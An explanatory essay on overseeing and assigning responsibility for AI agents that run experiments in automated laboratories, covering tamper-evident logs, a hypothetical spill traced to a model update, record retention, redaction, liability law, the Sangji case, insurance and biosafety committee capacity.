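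When manufacturers rely on people to check a model's output instead of testing the model thoroughly, Europe's draft Annex 22 would require them to monitor the checkers' performance and keep records of their reviews. Sachin Bhandari, a consultant, describes a case that shows why in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A client's AI tool rated the seriousness of manufacturing faults, and staff approved each rating because it looked plausible on its own. Months later, a review of all the ratings together showed that one site had never received a high one. The model had learned from a sterile factory and relied on words such as "sterile", but this site did packaging.

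Agents' records should also be searchable across hundreds of runs, for instance to find every request that came within 5% of a limit, and someone should search them before there is an incident.

PROV, a general standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, specifies how to connect an AI agent's request to the sample, machine and person involved, which none of these rules does. It describes history as entities (such as a culture or a data file), activities (such as a pump run) and agents (people, organisations or software that bear some responsibility), linked by fixed relations. For example, a pump run *used* a bottle of medium, a culture *was generated by* the pump run, and the control software *acted on behalf of* the principal investigator. An investigator can start from a contaminated tube and follow the links back to the request that produced it.

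PROV allows software to be recorded as an agent, but it has no specific place for a prompt or a model version. PROV-AGENT, an extension that researchers at Oak Ridge and elsewhere proposed in 2025, adds prompts, responses and individual uses of a model, so that each decision links to the data behind it. Both are formats, and the laboratory must decide what to record in them. A refused request, for example, appears only if someone has set up the software to record refusals.

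### Detecting a changed log

An operator who fears blame may be tempted to edit the log after an accident. A hash chain makes this much harder. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and a small change to the file produces a different fingerprint. In a chain, each new fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it:

*hᵢ* = H(*eᵢ* ‖ *hᵢ₋₁*)

Here *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, *hᵢ* is its fingerprint, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and H is the hash function, which in real systems is often SHA-256. A simplified version multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number of millilitres in the new entry, and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts from 1.

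| Entry | Original fingerprint | After someone changes the limit to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit set at 50 ml | 7 × 1 + 50 = 57 | 7 × 1 + 60 = 67 |
| 2. Agent requests 60 ml | 7 × 57 + 60 = 459, so 59 | 7 × 67 + 60 = 529, so 29 |
| 3. Pump delivers 60 ml | 7 × 59 + 60 = 473, so 73 | 7 × 29 + 60 = 263, so 63 |

If someone changed the limit in the first entry to make the agent's request look permitted, every later fingerprint would change. Deleting the second entry would also be detectable, because the last fingerprint would be 59 instead of 73. This toy example has only 100 possible fingerprints, so a forger could find a false log that still ended in 73. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody has found two files with the same fingerprint.

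The chain alone does not stop a forger who can rewrite the whole log, because 67, 29 and 63 also form a valid chain. The laboratory therefore has to send the latest fingerprint to someone outside the forger's control. If the software e-mails "73" to the biological safety officer every night, the officer can tell that a log ending in 63 is not the same log. Entries made since the last e-mail are unprotected, so a laboratory doing hazardous work might send one every few minutes.

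A hash chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If a faulty sensor records 20°C during a fire, the chain preserves the false reading. It also cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, such as a run someone starts from the manufacturer's software. An investigator needs a separate record to find those events. For example, if the log accounts for 412 millilitres of a reagent but 470 millilitres are gone from the bottle, 58 millilitres are unaccounted for. The instrument's run counter and the door sensor allow similar checks.

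### Reconstructing an overnight spill

Suppose an agent is growing a BSL-2 bacterium in 60-millilitre vessels, and the committee has approved at most 50 millilitres in each. One morning, a technician opens the robot's enclosure and puts a hand in spilled culture. The log contains these entries.

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Control software | Model changes from version 4.1 to 4.2; safety tests last passed on 4.1 |
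| 01:12 | Control software | Agent requests "volume: 45 ml" for vessel 7, which holds 40 ml |
| 01:12 | Approval system | 45 is below the limit of 50; request permitted |
| 01:13 | Pump | 45 ml delivered |
| 01:13 | Scale | Contents of vessel 7 stop rising at 60 ml |
| 01:14 | Leak sensor | Liquid in tray; alert sent to the person on call |
| 01:15 | Agent's notebook | "Vessel 7 topped up to 45 ml" |
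| 01:24 | Control software | No answer to alert; campaign paused |
| 07:50 | Door sensor | Enclosure opened; alert still unread |

The vessel should have contained 85 millilitres, so about 25 spilled. The notebook entry suggests that the agent wanted a total of 45 millilitres and should have requested 5, but the pump adds whatever amount is requested. In a related error, the approval software compared the added volume with a limit meant for the total. The person on call missed the alert, and the enclosure door opened even though the system had detected a leak.

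The investigator then looks at earlier requests. Version 4.1 had topped up vessels 200 times and always entered the amount to add. This was the third top-up since the change to 4.2. To check whether the update was responsible, the investigator gives each version the same information 20 times, with the pump disconnected. Version 4.1 enters 5 millilitres every time, while 4.2 enters 45 in eight of its 20 trials.

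That is good evidence that the new version reads the "volume" field differently. The university can go back to version 4.1, rename the field "volume to add", correct the check and lock the door when there is a leak. It can also warn the developer and other laboratories that use 4.2. The investigator will probably ask why the agent kept working after an update without passing its safety tests.

If the log didn't record model versions, the 18:00 entry would be missing. The investigator could still work out how much spilled, why the check failed and who missed the alert, and the university could still fix the check and the door. But the agent's mistake would look like one error in 203 top-ups by a single system, when it was one error in three top-ups by a new system.

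The investigator would also be unable to tell whether the developer had updated the model, someone at the university had reworded its instructions, or the old model had made a rare mistake. Repeating the request with today's model would not settle the question, because today's model may be neither the old version nor the updated one. If it answered correctly 20 times, the university might conclude that the error was a fluke and leave the same model running on its other robots.

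Recording the model version would have taken one line. If the developer does not reveal when a hosted model changes, the laboratory may detect a change by sending the same test questions every day and recording and comparing the answers, although a small update might not change any of them.

### How long to keep the records

The draft NIH policy would require institutions to keep biosafety committee records for three years from the final financial report, the general rule for federal grants. Institutions would have to keep committee minutes and incident reports on a public website for at least five years. If the minutes or reports contain records related to a grant, institutions would also have to keep them for as long as the grant rule requires and give them to the public on request during that time.

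These periods start at different times. Suppose the spill happens in February 2027, the grant ends in March, the university posts the incident report online in May, and it submits its final financial report in July. The three-year period ends in July 2030, but the incident report must stay online until May 2032. For almost two years, the university's conclusions could remain public after it had deleted the log they were based on.

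It is also unclear whether the three-year rule covers the agent's log, because a log on a laboratory server may not count as a committee record. It would probably count as a record of the grant that paid for the experiment, but privately funded work at the same university has no final federal financial report to start the three-year period. A committee can avoid this uncertainty by requiring the laboratory, as a condition of approval, to keep a log and retain it for at least as long as any related incident report stays online.

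OSHA requires employers to keep records of employees' exposure to toxic substances for 30 years, because diseases such as cancer can take decades to appear. Measurements of solvent vapour in a robot's room could fall under this rule. A laboratory that automatically deletes old sensor data should therefore store air measurements separately from readings such as the position of a robot arm.

An investigation may also need the model itself, which the log does not preserve. If a developer hosts the model, the contract should require it to keep the version involved in an incident available until the laboratory has had time to repeat the important requests on it.

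### Public reports and secrets

NIH wants the public to be able to read about incidents, but institutions often have the most reason to withhold the fullest records. The draft allows "appropriate and allowable redactions" in minutes and incident reports without defining them. It encourages open committee meetings when this is consistent with privacy, proprietary interests and national security.

A company sponsoring the work may want to hide the agent's instructions, the recipes it tried and the results. Most of this has little to do with safety. For the hypothetical spill, the public report could leave out the growth medium and the experiment's purpose and still explain the volume error, the failed check and the missed alert. It should also name the model version, even if the developer objects.

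Biosecurity is a better reason for secrecy, and it applies to parts of the record that look harmless. Companies that make DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) explains that these checks have relied largely on similarity to known hazards, and that AI can design sequences that look different but may work in the same way. If a laboratory published every sequence its software had refused alongside every sequence it had allowed, it would help someone find out what the software misses. The public report should therefore omit the refused requests that an investigator most needs, but it could give their number and general type.

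Public disclosure conflicts most with safety when the method itself is the hazard. If an agent accidentally made a pathogen resistant to a drug, a full explanation of the accident would also be instructions for repeating it. The public could still learn that the accident happened, whether anyone was exposed, how staff contained it and which model was involved. NIH and a few cleared reviewers would need the remaining details.

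Redaction can also hide negligence, so the investigator whose project went wrong should not decide what to remove. A biosafety committee could give that decision to a member who did not work on the project, and ask for a written reason for each deletion. The committee's two community members could read the reasons even when they can't see the deleted text.

If the university publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the complete record along with the redacted report, a reviewer who later gains access to the full record can confirm that nobody has altered it since. The university should add a long random number to the record before computing the fingerprint, and keep that number secret. Otherwise, if the redacted part were short, such as the name of one of a few hundred known pathogens, an outsider could try each name until the fingerprint matched.

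## Who answers for harm caused by an agent

A complete log can help an investigator work out what an agent did and which checks failed, but it isn't enough to determine who should have prevented the harm, who must pay for it, or whether anyone deserves blame. People use "responsible" in all three senses, although someone can be responsible in one and not in another.

The duty to prevent harm means assessing the hazard, setting limits and training staff before anything goes wrong. The duty to explain comes afterwards and means telling a regulator, a committee or the injured person what happened. Legal liability is an obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. Blame is the moral judgement that someone acted badly. An employer may have to pay for a technician's injury even if it took every sensible precaution and nobody blames it. A scientist who switched off a safety check may deserve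 blame even if, by luck, nobody got hurt.

### What each party owes now

For biological work, NIH's draft policy puts the main duty on the institution. Before research starts, the institution would have to give NIH a Biosafety Assurance that sets out "lines of authority and responsibility" for its biosafety programme. NIH would approve the assurance for up to four years and could later restrict or withdraw that approval. If the institution failed to comply with the assurance, NIH could attach conditions to its grants, end them, or take the failure into account in later funding decisions, but none of these penalties would compensate an injured person.

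The draft doesn't require the assurance to name anyone who answers for an agent. But the lines of authority are a natural place to record who may start an agent, change its limits and stop it.

| Party | What it owes now | To whom | Weak point when an agent chooses the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution | Compliance with NIH's rules | NIH | NIH can cut funding but compensates nobody |
| Principal investigator | Approval before work starts, supervision of staff, incident reports | The institution | The duty to supervise covers staff, not software |
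| Chemical hygiene officer | Technical advice on the chemical hygiene plan | The employer | No power to stop work unless the employer grants it |
| Operator | Training, protection and a chemical hygiene plan | Its employees | May not know why the agent chose an experiment |
| Cloud laboratory | The operator's duties, plus whatever its contracts promise | Its employees and customers | Receives the order, often without the agent's instructions |
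| Developer | Whatever its contracts promise, and products without dangerous defects | Its customers and people its products injure | NIH's and OSHA's laboratory rules give it no duties |

Giving a chemical hygiene officer the power to stop an agent may expose the officer to criminal liability. Under California's *Labor Code section 6423*, a supervisor with "direction, management, control, or custody" of a workplace or an employee commits a misdemeanor by knowingly or negligently breaking a serious safety standard. An officer who only gives advice probably doesn't fit that description, but one who can stop the work might. An employer that grants this power should also give the officer enough time to use it.

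Developers could do more to prevent harm. GovAI proposes that access to models with high-risk biological capabilities should depend on biosafety certification or assurances. Developers would then have a reason to ask who runs a laboratory before supplying it with the model.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. The argument starts from how people usually divide responsibility for a machine. The manual describes what the machine does in normal use, which lets the operator predict and control it. Someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

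Matthias thinks machines that learn break this arrangement. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own program since it left the factory. Applied to a lab agent, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

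1. A person is to blame for harm only if they could foresee it and control what caused it.
2. Nobody foresaw or controlled the agent's particular choice.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame.

The two premises use different standards of foresight, which weakens the argument. The first is plausible if it means foreseeing the kind of harm, but the second is true only if it means foreseeing the exact choice. Anyone familiar with the tests of these models can foresee that an agent free to choose solvents will sometimes choose a dangerous one, even if nobody foresees that it will order the wrong one on a particular night. People already judge one another by whether they could foresee the kind of harm. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even without having known which child would run out.

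Matthias considers statistical foresight and rejects it. Knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, he writes, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. This seems too quick, because blame has never required certainty. Suppose an agent makes a dangerous substitution once in 10,000 runs and does 1,000 runs a day. The probability of at least one such substitution in 30 days is

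1 − 0.9999³⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A scientist who knows the rate and starts the campaign without a check on substitutions can be 95% sure that at least one run will go wrong, even without knowing which.

Matthias's argument about control is stronger. A person often can't supervise a machine that works too fast or has information the person lacks. The designer of a system that learns by trial and error must also allow it to make some errors. But the designer can choose which errors are possible. For example, a temperature limit works even when nobody is watching, and people at Ginkgo decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use.

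The argument also assumes that society can't do without such machines. That may be true of planetary rovers, but a chemist comparing solvents can usually give an optimiser a fixed list or wait until someone is in the building. A chemist who chooses a riskier method when a safer one would do is exercising a form of control. Unlike the adaptive lift, most language models keep the same internal settings while a laboratory uses them, so the laboratory can test the version it will run.

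Some harm would still be nobody's fault. For example, two approved reagents might form a toxic gas that no careful chemist had reason to expect. This could also happen to a human chemist, and Matthias himself notes that society already spreads the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance.

A more common problem with agents is probably that several people each controlled part of what happened. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues warn that accountability becomes diffuse when agents act across institutions, which complicates liability. For example, if a scientist gave a vague instruction, a cloud laboratory left out a check and a developer ignored a complaint, each can blame the other two.

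### The death of Sheri Sangji

A death at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how the law has dealt with responsibility in an ordinary laboratory. On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano "Sheri" Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, was using a plastic syringe to move *tert*-butyllithium, a liquid that catches fire in air, between two sealed containers when the syringe came apart. She was not wearing a lab coat, and she died of her burns 18 days later.

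In December 2011, prosecutors charged the university's governing board and Patrick Harran, the chemistry professor who ran the laboratory. Harran faced four felony counts of wilfully violating state safety standards. Prosecutors accused him of failing to provide proper training, require protective clothing, or have an effective programme to prevent injuries. The Los Angeles Times (2018) describes his prosecution as probably the first American criminal case over an accident in an academic laboratory.

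Prosecutors settled with the board in July 2012, dropping the three charges against it in return for safety improvements and a $500,000 law scholarship in Sangji's name. Kevin Reed, UCLA's vice chancellor for legal affairs, told the student newspaper, the Daily Bruin (2012), that her death "was a tragedy but not a crime". A year later a judge refused to dismiss the case against Harran, who faced up to four and a half years in prison, according to the Daily Bruin's *Judge orders UCLA professor to stand trial in lab death case* (2013).

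The trial never took place. In June 2014, Harran agreed to 800 hours of community service, summer chemistry teaching and a $10,000 payment to a burn centre. He didn't have to plead guilty, but he acknowledged his role as Sangji's supervisor. According to UCLA, he and the university also agreed not to deny responsibility for the conditions in the laboratory. Sangji's family called the agreement little more than "a slap on the wrist". In September 2018, a judge ended it nine months early and dismissed the charges, over the prosecutors' objection.

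No court decided whether Harran was guilty, so the case is better evidence of how prosecutors approach a laboratory death than of what the law requires. The charges concerned training, clothing and planning, which a supervisor can correct before an accident. They didn't depend on anyone foreseeing that a syringe would come apart. A prosecutor could bring similar charges over a robot laboratory without knowing why the model chose a particular reaction.

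Proving that a supervisor acted wilfully might be harder when an agent runs the experiment. A professor could honestly have believed that the software would block dangerous orders. That belief might defeat a felony charge, but it would be a weaker defence against California's lesser offence, which also covers negligent violations.

It is hard to tell how much the prosecution improved safety. UCLA increased inspections, tightened its rules on protective equipment, and introduced a hazard assessment that laboratories must update every year or whenever conditions change. By its own account, it began these changes immediately after the fire, three years before the charges. The state's workplace safety agency had fined UCLA $31,875, while the university spent nearly $4.5 million on lawyers for itself and Harran.

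### When the nearest person takes the blame

Harran and UCLA argued that Sangji was an experienced chemist who had been trained in the procedure and chose not to wear protective gear. Automated laboratories may give institutions more chances to shift responsibility towards the person closest to the accident.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this pattern in other industries. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

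One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators relied on the level in a different tank, which stayed full. They thought the system had too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Early news reports emphasised human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the managers had left a recurring filter fault unfixed.

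Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

In a self-driving laboratory, the person most exposed to this kind of blame could be the technician who opens a vial, the student who slept through an alert, or whoever approved the plan. If sound plans were held back at the same rate as in ChemTriage, a person might have to review about 620 a day, which would allow 46 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If a dangerous plan got through, the reviewer's signature would be poor evidence of carelessness, since nobody could read the plans properly in that time.

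Before blaming someone, an investigator should ask whether that person had the necessary information, enough time, the authority to refuse, and a safe alternative. If not, the investigator should look at whoever designed the job.

### How the law decides who pays

An injured person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused their injury and losses by that failure. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test of reasonable care. A precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

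*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a program that checks boiling points costs $5,000 a year. It would prevent an injury that otherwise has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $900,000. *P* × *L* is $9,000, which is more than the program costs, so leaving it out would be careless. Courts rarely do this calculation, and nobody has reliable values of *P* for lab agents. The formula is still useful because *P* rises with the number of runs. A check that would be excessive for a chemist who does ten reactions a week may be essential for an agent that does thousands.

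An employer must also pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. An AI agent isn't legally an employee, so if a company replaces a careless chemist with an equally unreliable agent, an injured outsider may lose the simplest claim. They would have to show that a person set up the agent carelessly or that the product was defective.

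Courts and legislatures seem unwilling to let companies blame the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for bad advice it gave a customer, and held the airline liable. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, so courts could well have to decide whether a defendant needed to foresee the agent's particular choice or only the kind of failure.

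Workers' compensation covers most injured employees in the United States. It pays medical costs and part of lost wages, often about two-thirds, regardless of fault. In exchange, employees usually can't sue their employer for negligence, though they can sue other companies that contributed to the injury. A graduate student who doesn't count as an employee may not be covered. In Britain, employees can sue a negligent employer, and most employers must carry at least £5 million of insurance to cover these claims.

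Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. If a product left the factory with a fault, an American claimant doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Claims about AI are more likely to concern its design or a missing warning, and these usually depend on whether a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. American courts haven't settled whether software is a product.

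The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

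Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. A directive binds governments and not private companies, so someone injured in a country that missed the deadline would generally have to rely on that country's older law.

Under the directive, an injured claimant must prove a defect, the damage, and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence and presume a defect if the developer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The court must consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects caused by software updates under its control. The maker of Matthias's lift could therefore no longer escape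 liability just by showing that the lift had changed since it left the factory.

The directive covers injuries to people and damage to their private property or data. It doesn't cover property used only for professional purposes, so a university couldn't use it to recover the cost of a ruined robot. The Commission proposed separate rules to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew them in 2025.

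### An agent changes the solvent

Suppose a scientist at an American university asks an agent to improve a reaction that runs at 60°C in ethyl acetate, a common solvent. The instructions allow "an equivalent solvent" if supplies run out. The agent sends the job to a cloud laboratory in another state. The laboratory has no ethyl acetate left, so the agent orders diethyl ether, which also dissolves the reagents and is on the laboratory's approved list.

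Ethyl acetate boils at 77°C, but ether boils at 35°C. At 60°C, ether vapour in a sealed vial reaches more than twice atmospheric pressure. The laboratory's software checks stock and volumes but doesn't compare the temperature with the solvent's boiling point. The robot puts the hot vial, labelled only with a number, in a tray. A technician opens it, and the spray damages one eye.

The scientist could have prevented this by listing acceptable solvents, and the cloud laboratory by checking solvent and temperature together or by keeping vials locked away until they had cooled. It is less clear what the developer should have done, unless it knew that its model tended to make such swaps. A full explanation would need both the university's record of the instructions and the cloud laboratory's record of the run.

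Nobody had told the technician that the vial was hot or contained ether, although some colleagues may blame the technician for opening it, particularly if the technician wasn't wearing goggles.

Suppose the injury causes $900,000 in losses and workers' compensation pays $200,000 of it. The technician generally can't sue the cloud laboratory, and so sues the university and the developer. A jury assigns 50% of the fault to the cloud laboratory, 30% to the university and 20% to the developer. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the result is:

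| Source | Payment |
|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | $200,000 |
| University, 30% of $900,000 | $270,000 |
| Developer, 20% of $900,000 | $180,000 |
| Total | $650,000 |

The technician is left $250,000 short because they can't sue the party most at fault. The shortfall could grow, since the compensation insurer can often reclaim some of its payment from the damages. Some states would let the technician collect more than 30% from the university.

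Small changes to the facts would shift responsibility.

| Changed fact | Who has more to answer for |
|---|---|
| The scientist had forbidden substitutions, but only in the agent's prompt | The developer, if it had promised that the agent would obey, and the scientist for relying on a prompt |
| The cloud laboratory had turned off a temperature check to save time | The cloud laboratory |
| Five other laboratories had reported the same swap to the developer | The developer, if it gave no warning |
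| A supplier had labelled ether as ethyl acetate | The supplier |
| The technician knew the contents and temperature and had time to let the vial cool | The technician, though workers' compensation would normally still pay |

If the accident happened in an EU country where the new directive applied, the technician could claim against the developer without proving carelessness. The dispute would be about whether the agent was defective. A developer of a general-purpose model could argue that it had told customers not to connect the model to equipment without independent checks. That argument would be much weaker for a company that sold software specifically to run chemistry laboratories. A company that built such an agent around someone else's model could itself count as a manufacturer.

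### Four possible remedies

One remedy is to name a single responsible person for each campaign. Good laboratory practice already requires one for safety studies. Under the US rules, management must appoint this person, called the study director, before the study begins, as "the single point of study control". The director must ensure that staff follow the approved plan and that someone records any unforeseen event and corrects its effects.

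The international version of these rules also says who is responsible when a study runs at more than one site. A named scientist at the second site takes charge of the work there, while the study director keeps overall responsibility. A university and a cloud laboratory could do the same. In the solvent case, the cloud laboratory's scientist would have had to ask the university's study director about the ether, and one of them might have noticed its boiling point.

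Naming a director gives investigators someone to question and staff someone to warn. But a director who can't control the agent would be a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm they couldn't prevent. The institution should therefore let the director narrow the agent's limits, refuse to start a campaign and stop one at any time, and should cap the number of campaigns each director oversees. The institution should remain liable for compensation, since few scientists could pay $900,000.

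Organisations can divide the duties between them by contract without waiting for new laws. A university and a cloud laboratory could agree who checks substitutions, who tells whom about an accident, and who pays if a check fails. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues suggest giving an agent signed permission for one action at a time instead of broad access that lasts for months. The cloud laboratory could then reject any substitution that lacked a signed permission of its own. They also argue that an agent's autonomy should match the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions. On that principle, a contract might let the agent change solvents freely in open vials at room temperature, but never in heated, sealed ones.

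A contract can't take away the rights of a technician who never signed it. A promise in the contract to pay for harm also only helps if the company has the money, so a start-up with $100,000 in the bank can't usefully promise to cover a $900,000 injury.

Strict liability would make a company pay for accidents even if it had been careful. American law already applies it to some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. It would make proof easier and also discourage unnecessary experiments, as the legal economist Steven Shavell argued about risky activities in general in 1980. Suppose an agent does 100,000 runs a year and, with every reasonable precaution in place, still causes an accident in one of every 10,000, at an average cost of $50,000:

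100,000 × 1/10,000 × $50,000 = $500,000

Under negligence law, the careful operator pays none of the $500,000 and has no financial reason to do fewer runs. Under strict liability it pays the full amount, or $5 a run, so it would drop runs that it expected to be worth less than $5.

The operator is the best candidate for strict liability, because it controls the equipment and knows how many runs take place. A developer may not know that a customer has connected its model to a robot. Workers' compensation already gives employees limited payments without proof of fault, so strict liability would mainly help neighbours, visitors and students. It could also drive small, uninsured laboratories out of business after one bad accident.

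Insurance spreads the cost of harm and can improve safety. GovAI recommends that insurers, funders and investors consider biosafety standards when they decide whom to support. An insurer could charge less if a laboratory tested each new model, kept full logs and enforced its limits in software. But insurers have little accident data to base prices on, and some may prefer not to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. A laboratory that connects an agent to its robots should check whether its policy contains that exclusion.

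Shared models also make accidents harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 200 laboratories, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million accident. It expects two accidents a year, so it must charge each laboratory $10,000 a year to cover claims, plus its own costs. If the accidents are independent, the chance of seven or more in a year is below half a percent. But if all 200 laboratories use the same model, and a faulty update causes an accident in half of them, the insurer owes $100 million after collecting $2 million for claims. It would need to limit how many of its customers depend on one model, or require customers to install updates at different times.

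## Whether existing committees can do the work

To control a lab agent, people have to set its limits, retest it after updates, regularly read its logs, and decide on requests that go beyond what it is approved to do. Most of this work would fall to biosafety committees and safety officers, who already have other research to review.

### What committees already have

A local committee can know things that an application leaves out, such as whether the autoclave keeps breaking down or whether the night technician has ever dealt with a spill. Hosseini, Eisenman and colleagues point out in *Guidelines needed for the use of AI in the preparation or review* (2026) that a safety plan that suits one institution may be wrong for another with different facilities and funding. The committee also has authority, because research covered by NIH's rules can't start without its approval. It is used to projects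 that change, since it handles amendments all year.

Hosseini and colleagues think a committee's remit already covers AI-controlled robots that carry out experiments the committee oversees. If so, a committee can ask about an agent without waiting for NIH to mention agents in its policy.

Fox and Martens also want to extend existing committees to automated services instead of creating new bodies. They suggest screening protocols when users submit them, checking who the users are, and matching each user's access to the risk. An institution would settle these arrangements before buying the equipment. Once the service was running, it would aim to review every submission the rules cover.

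The roadmap is a proposal and doesn't report a trial in which a committee did this work. It also warns of a shortage of people who combine laboratory science, software and engineering, and a committee would need such people to review an agent properly.

Some evidence suggests that committees help with ordinary safety. *Measuring training effectiveness of laboratory biosafety program* surveyed people from 22 countries that received American AIDS funding who took a biosafety course between 2008 and 2014. Before the course, those whose laboratories had a safety committee gave positive answers to 70% of the questions about safety practice, compared with about 30% for those without one. After the course, the figure rose from 27% to 82% in laboratories that set up a committee, and from 30% to 63% in those that never did. Having a biosafety officer made much less difference.

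The last group had only nine respondents, and well-run laboratories may be more likely to form committees. The survey also measured basic practice, which is very different from judging whether software limits will work.

### Small teams and uneven committees

The first argument against relying on committees is that some institutions have few safety specialists. Gillum, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, surveyed American biosafety staff and committee contacts in March and April 2024. Of the 392 who gave the number of biosafety and biosecurity specialists at their institution, 87 (22%) reported one or none, while 137 (35%) reported five or more. Small teams are probably more common than this suggests, because several members of a large team could respond, but only one person from a one-person office. Respondents at institutions with larger teams also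 described better ways for staff to report rule-breaking, such as anonymous hotlines.

Biosafety teams have grown over the past decade, but their members' time is more divided. Tran (2025), in *Trends in Demographics Among Biosafety Professionals*, found that one-person teams fell from 30% of responses in 2013 to 18% in 2024. The share of professionals who spent more than three quarters of their time on biosafety also fell, from 42% in 2013 to 34% in 2023. The share aged 60 or over nearly doubled, to 21% in 2024, so many institutions will soon have to replace experienced staff while they learn to oversee AI agents.

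Committee members usually fit the work around their own research. At Seoul National University, the biosafety committee reviewed about 200 protocols a year with 12 members and one administrator, according to *Improvement plans on the operation of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee*. If two members read each protocol, each member would read about 33 a year.

Nobody seems to have measured how often biosafety committees miss a hazard. The nearest evidence on performance comes from institutional review boards, which review research on people. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* followed 807 protocols through 15 boards. Three boards took a median of 57 days to review a protocol, compared with 28.5 days for the other 12. Administrative checks took longer where each staff member handled more protocols, and less time where more of the staff were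 certified.

These figures don't measure quality, because a slow board may be a careful one. But if an agent does 1,000 runs a day and has to stop for 57 days while a committee considers an amendment, the laboratory loses 57,000 runs. The investigator therefore has a strong reason to ask for very loose limits at the start.

Compliance is uneven outside the United States too. *Analysis of compliance issues and influencing factors*, a study of BSL-2 laboratories in the Chinese city of Lishui, found that institutions met the standard for risk assessment in 84% of cases and for staff training in 82%. Among "other institutions", a mixed category, the compliance rate for biosafety committees was only 67%.

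Committees also regulate their own employers. In surveys by the biosafety association ABSA International, one respondent compared this to foxes guarding a hen house, because the official who recruits star scientists may also oversee compliance. Another, who had worked in laboratories with and without federal inspections, thought the uninspected ones were far less compliant. These are anonymous anecdotes from people who stand to gain authority, but who know the system firsthand. The two community members on each committee provide some independence, though they may find it hard to challenge a scientist on a technical point. A privately funded company may have no committee at all unless it is in a city like Cambridge.

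### The profession's request for money and authority

In a 2025 template letter for its members, *Strengthening Biosafety Oversight*, ABSA International called for investment in training, resources and staffing. In its March 2026 submission to NIH, it asked for biosafety oversight to have authority and funding comparable to those of the committees for human and animal research. The draft policy, released five months later, is meant to strengthen biosafety committees in line with those committees, and NIH acknowledges that this will take resources.

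The cost of that parity is hard to estimate. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2023 report by an accrediting association in which the annual budgets of human-research boards ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million, depending on staff and the number of studies. They found no comparable figures for biosafety committees, only anecdotes that the cost is similar.

New money wouldn't necessarily go to overseeing agents. In ABSA's surveys, where respondents could "like" one another's comments, a call to give biosafety committees the same leverage as the other committees received 12 likes. A comment urging NIH to prepare for AI-driven synthetic biology platforms that have limited human oversight received two. All these comments predate the August draft, and comments on the draft that mention AI or automation are hard to find. An institution could instead charge the automated laboratory for review,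 as it would for maintaining the robots. The oversight budget would then grow with the number of agents.

### Members who understand automation

A committee must have enough collective expertise to assess the research it reviews. That gives it a good reason to recruit an automation engineer, although the rules don't require one. ABSA wants a committee's membership to reflect the complexity of the institution's work, but its examples of useful expertise include occupational medicine, law and physical security but not software. Under the draft policy, NIH would require institutions to post their committee's roster online, so outsiders could check whether any member has the right background.

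Recruiting such a member may be difficult. Fox and Martens note that industry often outbids universities for people who know both laboratories and software. At a small institution, the only qualified person may be the one who built the self-driving laboratory, and members can't help approve their own projects. The other members might also defer to a lone expert on every question about the agent.

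An institution short of experts can borrow one from another university for the few meetings that concern agents. Fox and Martens similarly recommend sharing specialists between facilities within one institution. The other members can still judge the tests with forbidden orders themselves, since they need no programming skill to see that the robot has carried one out.

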